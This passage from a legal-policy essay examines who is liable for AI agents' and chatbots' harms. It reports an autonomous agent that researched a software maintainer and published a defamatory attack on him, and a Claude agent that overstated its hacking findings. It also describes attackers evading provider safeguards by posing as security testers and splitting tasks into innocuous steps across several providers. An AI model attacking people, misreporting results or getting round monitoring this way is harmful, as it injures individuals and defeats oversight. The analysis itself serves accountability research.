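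The judges treated Aesthetify's repair of the chatbot as evidence of control. After the association complained, the company had an instruction added to the chatbot's prompt and installed a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. Because these changes worked, the judges concluded that the company could have made them before launch, when it was easy to foresee that patients would ask about qualifications. They left open whether the outcome would change if a user provoked a false answer with a loaded question. They also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

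Nobody had sued the maker of the underlying model, so the court did not decide whether it could also be liable. The reasoning still favours model providers, because the agent developer writes the prompt and filters the replies. If Maria ran a restaurant and her booking agent wrongly told guests that the kitchen was nut-free, the Hamm court would hold her restaurant liable. She could not avoid liability by blaming OpenAI or Anthropic, although she might have a contract claim against whoever built the agent.

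On 11 November 2025, another chamber of the Munich court held OpenAI liable for output that infringed copyright in song lyrics, in a suit brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, according to Förster's (2026) lecture slides on AI law. It also held that memorising a text inside a model is a form of copying. OpenAI has appealed. The court rejected the argument that users were responsible because they had typed the prompts, since the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data. Because that reasoning concerns what OpenAI put into the model, it would apply whether the lyrics came out through ChatGPT or through an API. It would help less against a provider whose model wrote a new false statement at an operator's request.

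Vetrugno thinks these rulings converge, and also lists a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle under competition law. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That fits Google, xAI and Aesthetify, but an API provider does not present its model's output to the public unless it also runs the product.

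### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The DSA also imposes duties, the heaviest of which fall on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates these as either very large online platforms or very large online search engines. PPC Land (2026) reported that ChatGPT entered the search category with 159.1 million users, by OpenAI's own count, where it joined only Google Search (364 million) and Microsoft's Bing (119 million). Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, found that ChatGPT's search feature already had 120.4 million users in the six months to September 2025.

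In its one paragraph of published reasoning, the Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web, and calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Under the DSA, a service counts as a search engine if people can use it to look through more or less the whole web, whatever form the results take, so a chatbot that searches the web and answers in prose fits the definition.

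OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections, public health and minors, among other things. It must also pay for independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Fines for breaches can reach 6% of global revenue.

How much of ChatGPT these duties cover is uncertain, and outsiders cannot settle the question until the Commission publishes its full decision. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* repeats Politico's example that asking for the candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the DSA, said that the strongest duties miss the risks of the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means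 for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reads the designation more broadly, because the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. OpenAI must also assess its service's "related systems", which could include the chat function and which the Commission can investigate.

Sources give different deadlines. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, gives four months, and PPC Land gives the end of December 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* give January 2027. These are consistent, since four months from 31 August end at the turn of the year. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) reports the end of November, which does not fit the four-month period and is probably a mistake.

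### Why the Commission did not call it a platform

The Commission has not explained why it chose "search engine" over "platform". The Next Web's theory is that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that OpenAI merely hosts third-party material, because platform law assumes that users upload the content. That would have given OpenAI a valuable argument, even though ChatGPT writes its answers itself.

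The theory is plausible, but a designation does not itself grant or remove an exemption. Article 6 protects the storage of a customer's information whichever tier the service is in, so a platform label would have given OpenAI only a talking point in court. A simpler explanation for why ChatGPT was not labelled a platform is that the DSA defines an online platform as a host that spreads its users' information to the public, as Reddit and Roblox do, while a private conversation with ChatGPT reaches one person.

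The search label also doesn't settle whether OpenAI is exempt from liability, because the DSA covers search engines without saying whether they are conduits, caches or hosts. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, the EU's member states wanted to give search engines the exemption for caches, but the final law left that out. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts, because they store people's queries to improve and personalise results. If they are right, OpenAI could claim the host exemption for what its users type, but not easily for the replies, since those come from its own model.

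### Where a bare model API falls

The designation applies to ChatGPT, and an API differs from it in ways that matter under the DSA. Lorente and Gardhouse point to stored conversations and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can set up and share, to show that ChatGPT is partly a host. With an API, an agent's program usually resends the whole transcript with every call, so the provider doesn't need to store anything for the customer. If the provider keeps logs, it does so mainly to detect abuse, which is its own purpose and not a service the customer requested. It stores even less for customers with zero retention. But the provider is a host for any files the customer uploads or conversations the customer asks it to save.

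The conduit exemption fits no better, because it requires that the provider neither select nor change the information, and a model's reply is new information. Even when Maria's agent sends the model a review she wrote herself to pass on, the model's output determines whether her text appears in the tool call and what surrounds it. A provider would have a reasonable argument if the text came back word for word, but Article 4 describes the transmission of data through a network, and courts might not extend it to a computation that returns its input.

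A plain API is also unlikely to be a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse suggest that even a model without web access might qualify, because it answers the same kinds of questions from what it learned in training. That stretches a definition based on searching websites. An API with a search tool that runs on the provider's servers comes closer to meeting the definition. But the top tier would still require 45 million users, and it is unclear whether someone using a developer's agent counts as a user of the underlying API.

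Most of what an API returns therefore seems to fall outside the exemptions. That does not in itself make the provider liable, just as losing the DMCA's safe harbour did not make Cox liable. A victim still needs a claim under national law. The Munich judgment supports arguments for and against liability. A model provider has influence over the algorithms, as Google did, and its model composes the words. But unlike Google with its overviews, it does not offer the finished statement to the public.

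If the restaurant owner in Maria's town wanted to stop an agent's invented story about leftovers, the easiest target would be Maria or the review site, which is a host and must act on a proper notice. The model provider might count as an indirect interferer, a category that in German law includes anyone who willingly helps cause an infringement and had the legal power to prevent it, even without knowing the facts that made it unlawful. The owner would first have to find out which provider it was. After a complaint, the provider would probably have to check what it reasonably could, but it has no copy of the review to delete and may have no logs that identify the customer. No German court seems to have ruled on such a claim.

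The exemptions also help little when an agent acts, for example by deleting other guests' reservations, because Article 6 covers only liability for stored information. A claim for damage to property might instead fall under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Providers outside the exemptions also lose Article 7's assurance that voluntary checks won't count against them and Article 8's protection from general monitoring duties.

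### An exemption in exchange for duties

In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo propose deliberately extending the DSA to generative AI, even though its categories fit poorly. Providers would take on the DSA's duties, including risk assessments, transparency and priority treatment for reports from expert organisations known as trusted flaggers. In return, they would get the liability rule for hosts, so they would answer for illegal output only if they failed to act after a notice.

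Their practical reason is that the Commission can investigate X because Grok is part of it, but it might have no power under the DSA over an identical standalone chatbot. They also think strict liability for the products of a "black box" would be harsh on providers and would hurt Europe's competitiveness. Ershad Tavanadoost goes further by proposing a new legal category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries".

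Bassini and Palumbo state the main objection themselves. The host exemption exists because hosts lack editorial control over what others post, and a company whose system produces the content looks more like a content provider, since the user supplies only the prompt. The objection matters in practice because, as the Munich judges pointed out, the exemption may leave nobody liable for a defamation that the chatbot invented. A compromise would limit the exemption to output that a user deliberately sought, because that user could still be sued. With agents, however, it may be hard to establish what the user wanted once the agent has taken forty steps, and many operators will have wanted the result but not the method.

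A second difficulty with the exchange is that small and medium-sized firms, which Bassini and Palumbo say would benefit especially from their approach, fall below the threshold of 45 million users. These firms would get the exemption without the risk assessments and audits that are supposed to justify it. They would still have to handle notices, and a notice about a generated text is harder to satisfy than one about a stored post because the provider has to stop the system from producing the text again. The duties would have to depend on the model's risk as well as its number of users, and the DSA was not designed that way.

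### What the AI Act asks of model providers

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, applies whether or not a company is a host. Since August 2025 it has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, including for the businesses that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also test them against attack, assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission began to enforce these rules in August 2026, and according to The Next Web it first questioned companies about their security procedures.

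The AI Act does not fit agents well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that it gives relatively little attention to people who misuse agents. Most agents count as AI systems, but most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, such as education or the administration of justice. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, and even then they would not normally apply to an agent that books tables or posts reviews.

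The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is much more demanding. It is voluntary, but providers can use it to show compliance with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues describe its requirements on misuse prevention and cybersecurity as extensive. Its suggested measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. They also include techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify which model an agent uses. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider should send a first report within five days.

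All of this applies to systemic risks, which under the Code are mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale hacking and large-scale manipulation. That list covers an agent that helps a criminal break into a power company, but probably not one that sends fake invoices to a few hundred small businesses, even though its victims lose money. Bassini and Palumbo add that duties on the model cannot replace safeguards in the finished product, where somebody decides what the agent may do without asking.

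The Act also gives victims little recourse. The Munich publishers could not base their claim on it, because it offered them at most a complaint to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws. The court did describe Google as a "provider" in the Act's sense when it attributed the overview to Google, so the Act's terms may affect who is held responsible for an output. But monitoring an API as the Code recommends does not exempt a provider from damages.

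## The matplotlib incident: one agent, several model providers

In February 2026 an agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. Much like the restaurant owner in Maria's town, Shambaugh could not tell who ran the agent or which company's model had written the text.

### A rejected contribution

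Matplotlib's volunteers had been receiving so much poor AI-written code that they required a human who understood each change to be involved in submitting it. Shambaugh had also set aside one small speed improvement as a "good first issue", a task meant to help new programmers join the project. He explained in a post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that describing and benchmarking the improvement took him longer than making it would have.

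On GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a solution under the name MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh closed it. Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026) reports that the account replied with a link to an article it had written about his "gatekeeping" and told him to judge the code, not the coder.

The article ran to about 1,100 words and attributed the rejection to insecurity. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) adds that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, but the article stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the article.

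### What rests on the operator's word

The submission, the comment, the articles and the account's GitHub activity were all public. Shambaugh charted the activity and found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The Shamblog puts the article eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. The pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because one short message from the operator would not have changed it.

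The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously about six days after the article appeared. In the statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, they describe a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. They deny telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it was published. They say they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

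They also released the agent's "soul" file, the standing instructions that give an agent its personality in OpenClaw, the software it ran on. The file described the agent as a scientific programming god and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. An OpenClaw agent can edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared.

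No outsider has verified this account. The agent had published a nearly identical soul file, but the operator controlled the agent, so the match adds little support. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human did it all. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that prompting one to do it is trivial.

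The operator said they had switched between models from several companies, in Shambaugh's paraphrase "such that no one company had the full picture". The wording doesn't make clear whether they intended that effect. The claim to have used several providers matters most to model providers but has the least support. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the underlying model as unknown, so even the number of companies involved is unconfirmed.

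The claim is at least plausible. OpenClaw's *Model providers* covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, several Chinese companies, and programs that run a model on the user's own computer. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* shows that changing an agent's main model takes a few lines in a settings file.

### How much one provider could have seen

Switching model providers hides less from each one than it might seem to, because an agent's program normally resends whatever the model needs with each call. The soul file describes an agent that starts every session fresh and relies on its files for memory. The article discussed the rejection and Shambaugh's earlier work, so the request that produced it presumably contained material on both. If a single model wrote the article, its provider probably received most of the information needed to recognise an attack on a named person.

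Suppose, for illustration, that three companies' models had each handled one step:

| Step | What the request would probably contain | How it would look by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Shambaugh's record | His username and a command to list his past contributions | Routine research for a software project |
| Write the article | The rejection, the research and the soul file | A hostile blog post about a named individual |
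| Publish it | A command to add a page to a website | An ordinary upload |

The first company would have had no reason to object. The second would have seen the misuse in a single request. The third might have seen the text too, if the program sent it the whole transcript, but it might equally have seen only a file name. That makes the incident a less severe case of split misuse than the hacking example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze, where no single request reveals the project. If the operator had divided a break-in among three companies, each could have examined its own traffic carefully and found nothing.

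Hostility is also easier to recognise than illegality. The line "It's insecurity, plain and simple" reads as opinion, which American libel law largely protects, while invented facts about a person can be defamatory. No court has considered the article. A provider's misuse monitoring could have flagged the tone, but the provider could not have told from the request alone which details about Shambaugh were false.

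Shambaugh observes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked on their websites. An agent's request is different because its context includes the agent's personality, grievance and habit of blogging, and because API customers don't get the instructions that providers use on their consumer websites. The operator may also have been using an openly available model with weaker refusals, in which case no provider could have refused the request.

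### The operator, the host and the software's authors

The operator comes closest to being a publisher. They told the agent to create the website and to blog often, and they controlled the accounts on which the article appeared. The Hamburg court's reasoning about the account that xAI ran for Grok therefore applies well to them. If the operator's version of events is true, their instruction "you respond, dont ask me" is good evidence of the negligent supervision that Gabison and Xian describe.

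Under American law, the operator could argue that Section 230 protects them, because it covers users of an online service as well as the companies that run it, and the words came from someone else, namely the company whose model wrote them. But a person responsible for content even "in part" loses that protection, and a court could find that an instruction to blog, combined with a file telling the agent never to stand down, was enough. If the defence failed, the operator's conduct over the following days would also count against them, because they knew about the complaints, told the agent to "act more professional", and left the article up. In England, Demon Internet lost its defence for leaving up a stranger's posting after a complaint, and the operator's connection to this article was much closer.

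GitHub was the host of both the article, which was on its website publishing service GitHub Pages, and the comment linking to it. Under EU law, GitHub could have lost its exemption after a proper notice if the article was illegal and this was clear without detailed legal examination, which is doubtful for an accusation about somebody's motives. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect GitHub from a libel claim even if it ignored the notice. GitHub had the practical power to delete the page under either system.

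Shambaugh asked GitHub not to use the broader version of that power. He wanted it to keep the account so that a public record would survive, and he asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account had gone inactive by the time he published the operator's statement. The agent's apology was still online on 20 March, when Longterm Wiki stored its copy. So the incident never tested takedown, and it shows that a victim may prefer to have the evidence kept.

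None of the three roles fits OpenClaw's developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter Steinberger created the program, which is open source and runs on users' own hardware. It keeps all its data on the user's machine, with no central server between user and agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The developers therefore did not carry, store or present the article. Their position resembles Sony's after it sold a Betamax recorder, when it had no further contact with the buyer and no way to stop a particular user.

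A claim against OpenClaw's developers would have to concern its design. The default soul file tells an agent "You're becoming someone" and invites it to rewrite the file. Shambaugh considers it possible that such edits gradually changed the agent's personality until an attack like this became likely. If so, a safer default might have prevented the attack, although the operator could have changed the default back. A complaint to the developers could improve the next version, but would not change a copy already running.

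### The model provider in each role

The EU's conduit exemption fits at most the last step, in which a model might have passed a finished article to an upload command. It doesn't fit the drafting, because the company whose model drafted the article had no finished text to transmit. If the exemption did cover a model provider, Shambaugh would have no damages claim against it, and sending it a notice would change nothing except perhaps the prospects of a court order against future harm.

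If the model provider were treated as a host, it would have to remove its copy of the article after a proper notice, but its only copy would be in its logs, if it kept any. Deleting that copy would satisfy the host's duty but would not help Shambaugh, because the article would remain on GitHub. It would also destroy evidence about which customer was running the agent.

Host status could still matter for what happened next. If someone tells a provider that a particular customer's agent is defaming people, the provider now knows about the problem, and its excuse is weaker if it then answers more requests of the same kind. But the host rule applies to stored items, and the provider's later conduct consists of new replies. A court would have to stretch the rule from removing an illegal page to refusing to help write another one.

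Publisher status would help the victim by not depending on a notice, but a private person suing for libel in the United States would generally still have to show at least negligence, even if a court followed *Bouck* and denied the provider Section 230 protection for the invented details. The Hamburg reasoning about presenting a statement as one's own also does not fit a company that never showed MJ Rathbun's article to the public.

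Shambaugh would also have to prove which provider's model wrote the false sentences. A provider whose model only looked up his record did not publish anything about him, and neither did one whose model handled the agent's bug fixes the next morning. If the operator had several models revise the article, each provider could say that another's model wrote the sentences. The proof would be in the providers' logs, which may expire after 30 days or, for a customer with zero retention, may never have existed. The operator's machine might hold a complete record, but Shambaugh would first need to find the operator.

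### What a notice could have achieved

A notice to GitHub needs little more than a web address and a reason. GitHub can then review the page and decide whether to delete it. Copies and retellings would survive. Ars Technica, for example, published and then retracted a story about the incident that contained AI-invented quotations from Shambaugh. Even so, removal would have broken the direct links that seemed to win the agent most of its sympathy.

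The same notice would give a model provider the address of a page it does not control. To act on it, the provider's staff would have to trace the article back to a customer. They may be able to do this by searching their logs for the distinctive name crabby-rathbun, which the agent's GitHub commands probably included, unless the customer has zero retention and there are no logs to search. Some agents also reach models through a relay such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies, so the search might lead only to the relay's account.

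Once the provider has found the customer, it can refuse particular requests or close the account. Either step might prevent a second article but would not affect the first, and the agent might keep running. OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains that the program retries when a provider fails and can then move to the next model on the operator's list. An operator who had set up a second company's model could lose one account and notice only a short interruption.

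Even if Shambaugh had notified every large provider and each had acted correctly, the agent might have stayed online. Hugging Face's guide includes a model that runs on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, with no outside company involved. Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down, which is accurate for the agents as a group. But a provider can stop supplying its model to a particular agent, and an operator who depends on a strong commercial model may find the replacement noticeably worse.

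Educated Guesswork concludes more broadly from the same facts that policy should concentrate on the downstream effects of misuse. It argues that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, that sophisticated users can turn to open models, and that harmful text, once written, spreads through existing channels. This argument is hard to dispute for an article already on the web, but it is less persuasive about the drafting stage. MJ Rathbun's operator, by their own account, was giving the agent very little attention, so a refusal at that stage might have been enough to end the matter.

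Readers commenting on The Shamblog said people had tried to stop the agent by filling its GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. This could work only if the agent was using Claude when it read those pages. The agent kept submitting code, but this proves little because it may have been using another model or never have opened the GitHub comments. Chatbots had also kept ending the conversation when Shambaugh asked them to research his case, and the readers thought the string was accidentally causing this.

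The provider's remedies do have one advantage over the host's. Shambaugh's larger fear is one person running a hundred agents that gather information on thousands of people and publish attacks on them. Hosts would have to deal with those pages one at a time, across every site the agents used. If all hundred agents depended on one API account, the provider could stop them all by closing it. If the operator spread them across several providers, most of that advantage would disappear unless the providers shared what they found.

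### Finding the operator

A provider can do so little about an article already published that its records may be more useful to a victim than its power to refuse. Throughout the incident, Shambaugh did not know who was responsible. He called for rules that would let people identify AI agents and trace them to their owners, and that platforms would have to enforce.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that this is more than a practical obstacle, because some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries. They developed 20 diagnostic questions to detect such conditions and applied them to OpenClaw, using the program's documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's report. Of the 20 questions, 17 indicated a problem of this kind. In the matplotlib case, they found that the only actor anyone could identify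 was the agent, which operated under a human-sounding identity.

That was true for Shambaugh at first, but "however hard anyone tries" goes too far for this case. He later found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. GitHub presumably held sign-up details and connection records for the account, and any commercial model provider would probably have had an email address and a payment method. A court can order companies to hand over such records, though the details may be false and a lawsuit may cost more than the victim can afford. Using several providers would have made the operator easier to identify, because each extra paid account meant one more company that might know who they were.

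## What providers' monitoring finds, and what knowledge brings

In the matplotlib incident, the victim reported the problem. In two other cases, a model provider detected the problem first through misuse monitoring, its automated and human review of traffic for harmful use. Anthropic caught a state-backed hacking campaign in September 2025 and published a report on it. OpenAI flagged and closed a Canadian teenager's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. She killed eight people the following February, and dozens of plaintiffs are now suing the company. The Canadian case involves a chatbot, not an agent, but it shows most directly how plaintiffs can use a provider's own flag against it.

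### A campaign that looked like security testing

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people mostly approved the move from one stage to the next. Claude also overstated findings and claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so its operators had to check its results.

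The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked proper by itself. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several a second, a rate no person could match by typing. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but does not say how long the group had been at work by then.

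Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also informed industry partners, and in November published its report, which omits the victims' names and the number of accounts banned. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for hacking and began building tools to catch automated attacks earlier.

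Anthropic's servers had processed the text of every request from the start, but a victim of an early intrusion would have trouble showing that Anthropic knew about it, because the text described authorised testing. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg thought Meta might have learned of a fraud from what the scammers typed into its ad tool, but that theory is weaker when a user types a plausible lie.

After detecting the suspicious activity, Anthropic could identify accounts and targets, which is far more than Cox learned from MarkMonitor's notices. If Anthropic had left a known account open and the group had used it to break into another company on the eighth day, that company could have accused Anthropic of aiding and abetting, because Anthropic knew what the account was for and kept responding to it. Investigators may want to watch for longer, since every ban warns the attackers, but each extra day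 adds to that legal risk.

### An account closed eight months before a shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

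OpenAI's software had flagged her account the previous June, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reported that staff debated whether to contact the police and decided against it. The company said the activity fell short of its threshold for a referral, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

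Van Rootselaar had meanwhile opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack. OpenAI later wrote that if it discovered the June account now, it would report it to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an apology to the town.

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April for negligence and for aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They allege that the company kept quiet to protect its reputation and its planned stock-market listing, and that its "ban" only deactivated one account (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Thirty people who were at the school sued on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI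 for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on 21 September, asserting that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Bond reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that public relations played no part. No court has yet tested either account.

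### What the flag is worth in court

In September, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits so that courts in British Columbia could hear them, arguing that the witnesses, the records and the relevant laws on policing, mental health and firearms are there. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, counted dozens of such motions. A further motion denies that OpenAI had any duty to tell the police. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that a less redacted version became public on 7 December, some weeks after OpenAI filed the motion. By the end of the first week of December, the court had not ruled on either point.

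American negligence law does not usually require anyone to warn others about what a third person may do. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says it does not share the duty of a psychotherapist "whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person".

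That wording gives OpenAI two defences, because a chatbot company has not taken anyone on as a patient and the June chats may not have named a target. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI had specialists read the chats, assess the danger and decide whether to call the police, which is close to what a therapist does with a threat. In the Florida State University suit, OpenAI's defence is that it could not have known the gunman's plans. That would be much harder to argue about an account its own staff had read and debated.

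The flag is less useful for the claim of aiding and abetting. It shows that OpenAI was worried about one account, which it then closed. The plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI gave assistance after it knew, and any later assistance came through an account that OpenAI says it had not connected to her.

The plaintiffs may try to find that knowledge in the chatbot's own behaviour. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI cites these figures as evidence that ChatGPT did not help her, disputing a *Mother Jones* report that it had advised her on getting round its moderation. The plaintiffs can ask why so many refusals did not lead anyone to investigate the user. Seeborg was willing to treat Meta's automated ad review as a source of knowledge, but a refusal is weaker evidence because the model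 only declined to answer and reported nothing to anyone.

OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of guidance on weapons and references to other people. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law that limits when providers may disclose customers' messages. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The parties still have to negotiate over the complete logs.

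### Who has to report a threat

If the Stored Communications Act did cover chatbots, it would affect referrals to the police as well as court files. The Act lets a provider volunteer messages to the authorities when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury requires it. An account that describes shootings but gives no date or target might not qualify, so a company that lowered its threshold for calling the police could violate the Act. Corley's finding concerned only the sealing of documents, but it helps a provider that wants to report more.

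The clearest federal duty to report in the United States covers the sexual exploitation of children. Providers must tell a national clearing house about apparent abuse material once they know of it, but they do not have to search for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image, so this is not a count of offenders.

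Canada has no clear rule on what an AI company must do when its systems detect danger, as CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, complains. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* proposes bringing consumer chatbots under planned legislation, because no Canadian regulator can currently examine companies' decisions in these cases. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, similarly complained to Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are the ones who make money from them.

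In the European Union, whether a provider must report a threat depends on its role. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to inform the authorities promptly once it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The danger need not be imminent. If courts accepted Lorente and Gardhouse's view that ChatGPT is partly a host, OpenAI might well have had to report an account like Van Rootselaar's in Europe. It would probably have no such duty if the same words were sent through a bare API.

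### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software looks for signs of trouble using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Trained staff then review the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts and take steps to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal.

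OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It says it applies this test flexibly because people do not always mention the target, the means and the timing. In Van Rootselaar's case, the software and the first review worked, but closing her account did not keep her out, and OpenAI later said that her case had not met the test for referral to the police. In the espionage case, the initial detection was slow.

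In Florida, a referral from OpenAI led to an arrest. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages soon turned into plans to kill his former girlfriend before the end of a month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. The woman had kept screenshots of his harassment. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a *USA Today* report. The case was comparatively easy because he had identified a victim and a deadline, and the police could check the threat against her screenshots.

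OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so it is impossible to say how far Tumbler Ridge changed the company's practice. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

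Authorities also request information from providers. OpenAI reported 620 government requests for non-content user data in the first half of 2026, up from 224 in the previous six months, when it disclosed data in 146 cases. Requests for content rose from 75 to 146.

Figures on bans are scarcer and harder to compare. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a single network may involve many accounts. One threat-research index attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, but that count doesn't show how many customers lost access either.

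Providers share some of what they find. Anthropic notified industry partners about the espionage campaign, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes its published case studies as a way to help others spot the same threats, partly because an operator may use several companies' models. Another provider can learn from a public case study what to look for, but not which of its own customers to investigate. Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked ChatGPT's newer version and would use another AI tool, according to OpenAI's motion, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI cites this as evidence that its safeguards worked. If she did switch, the safeguards moved her to a company that had no record of the June flag.

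### False alarms

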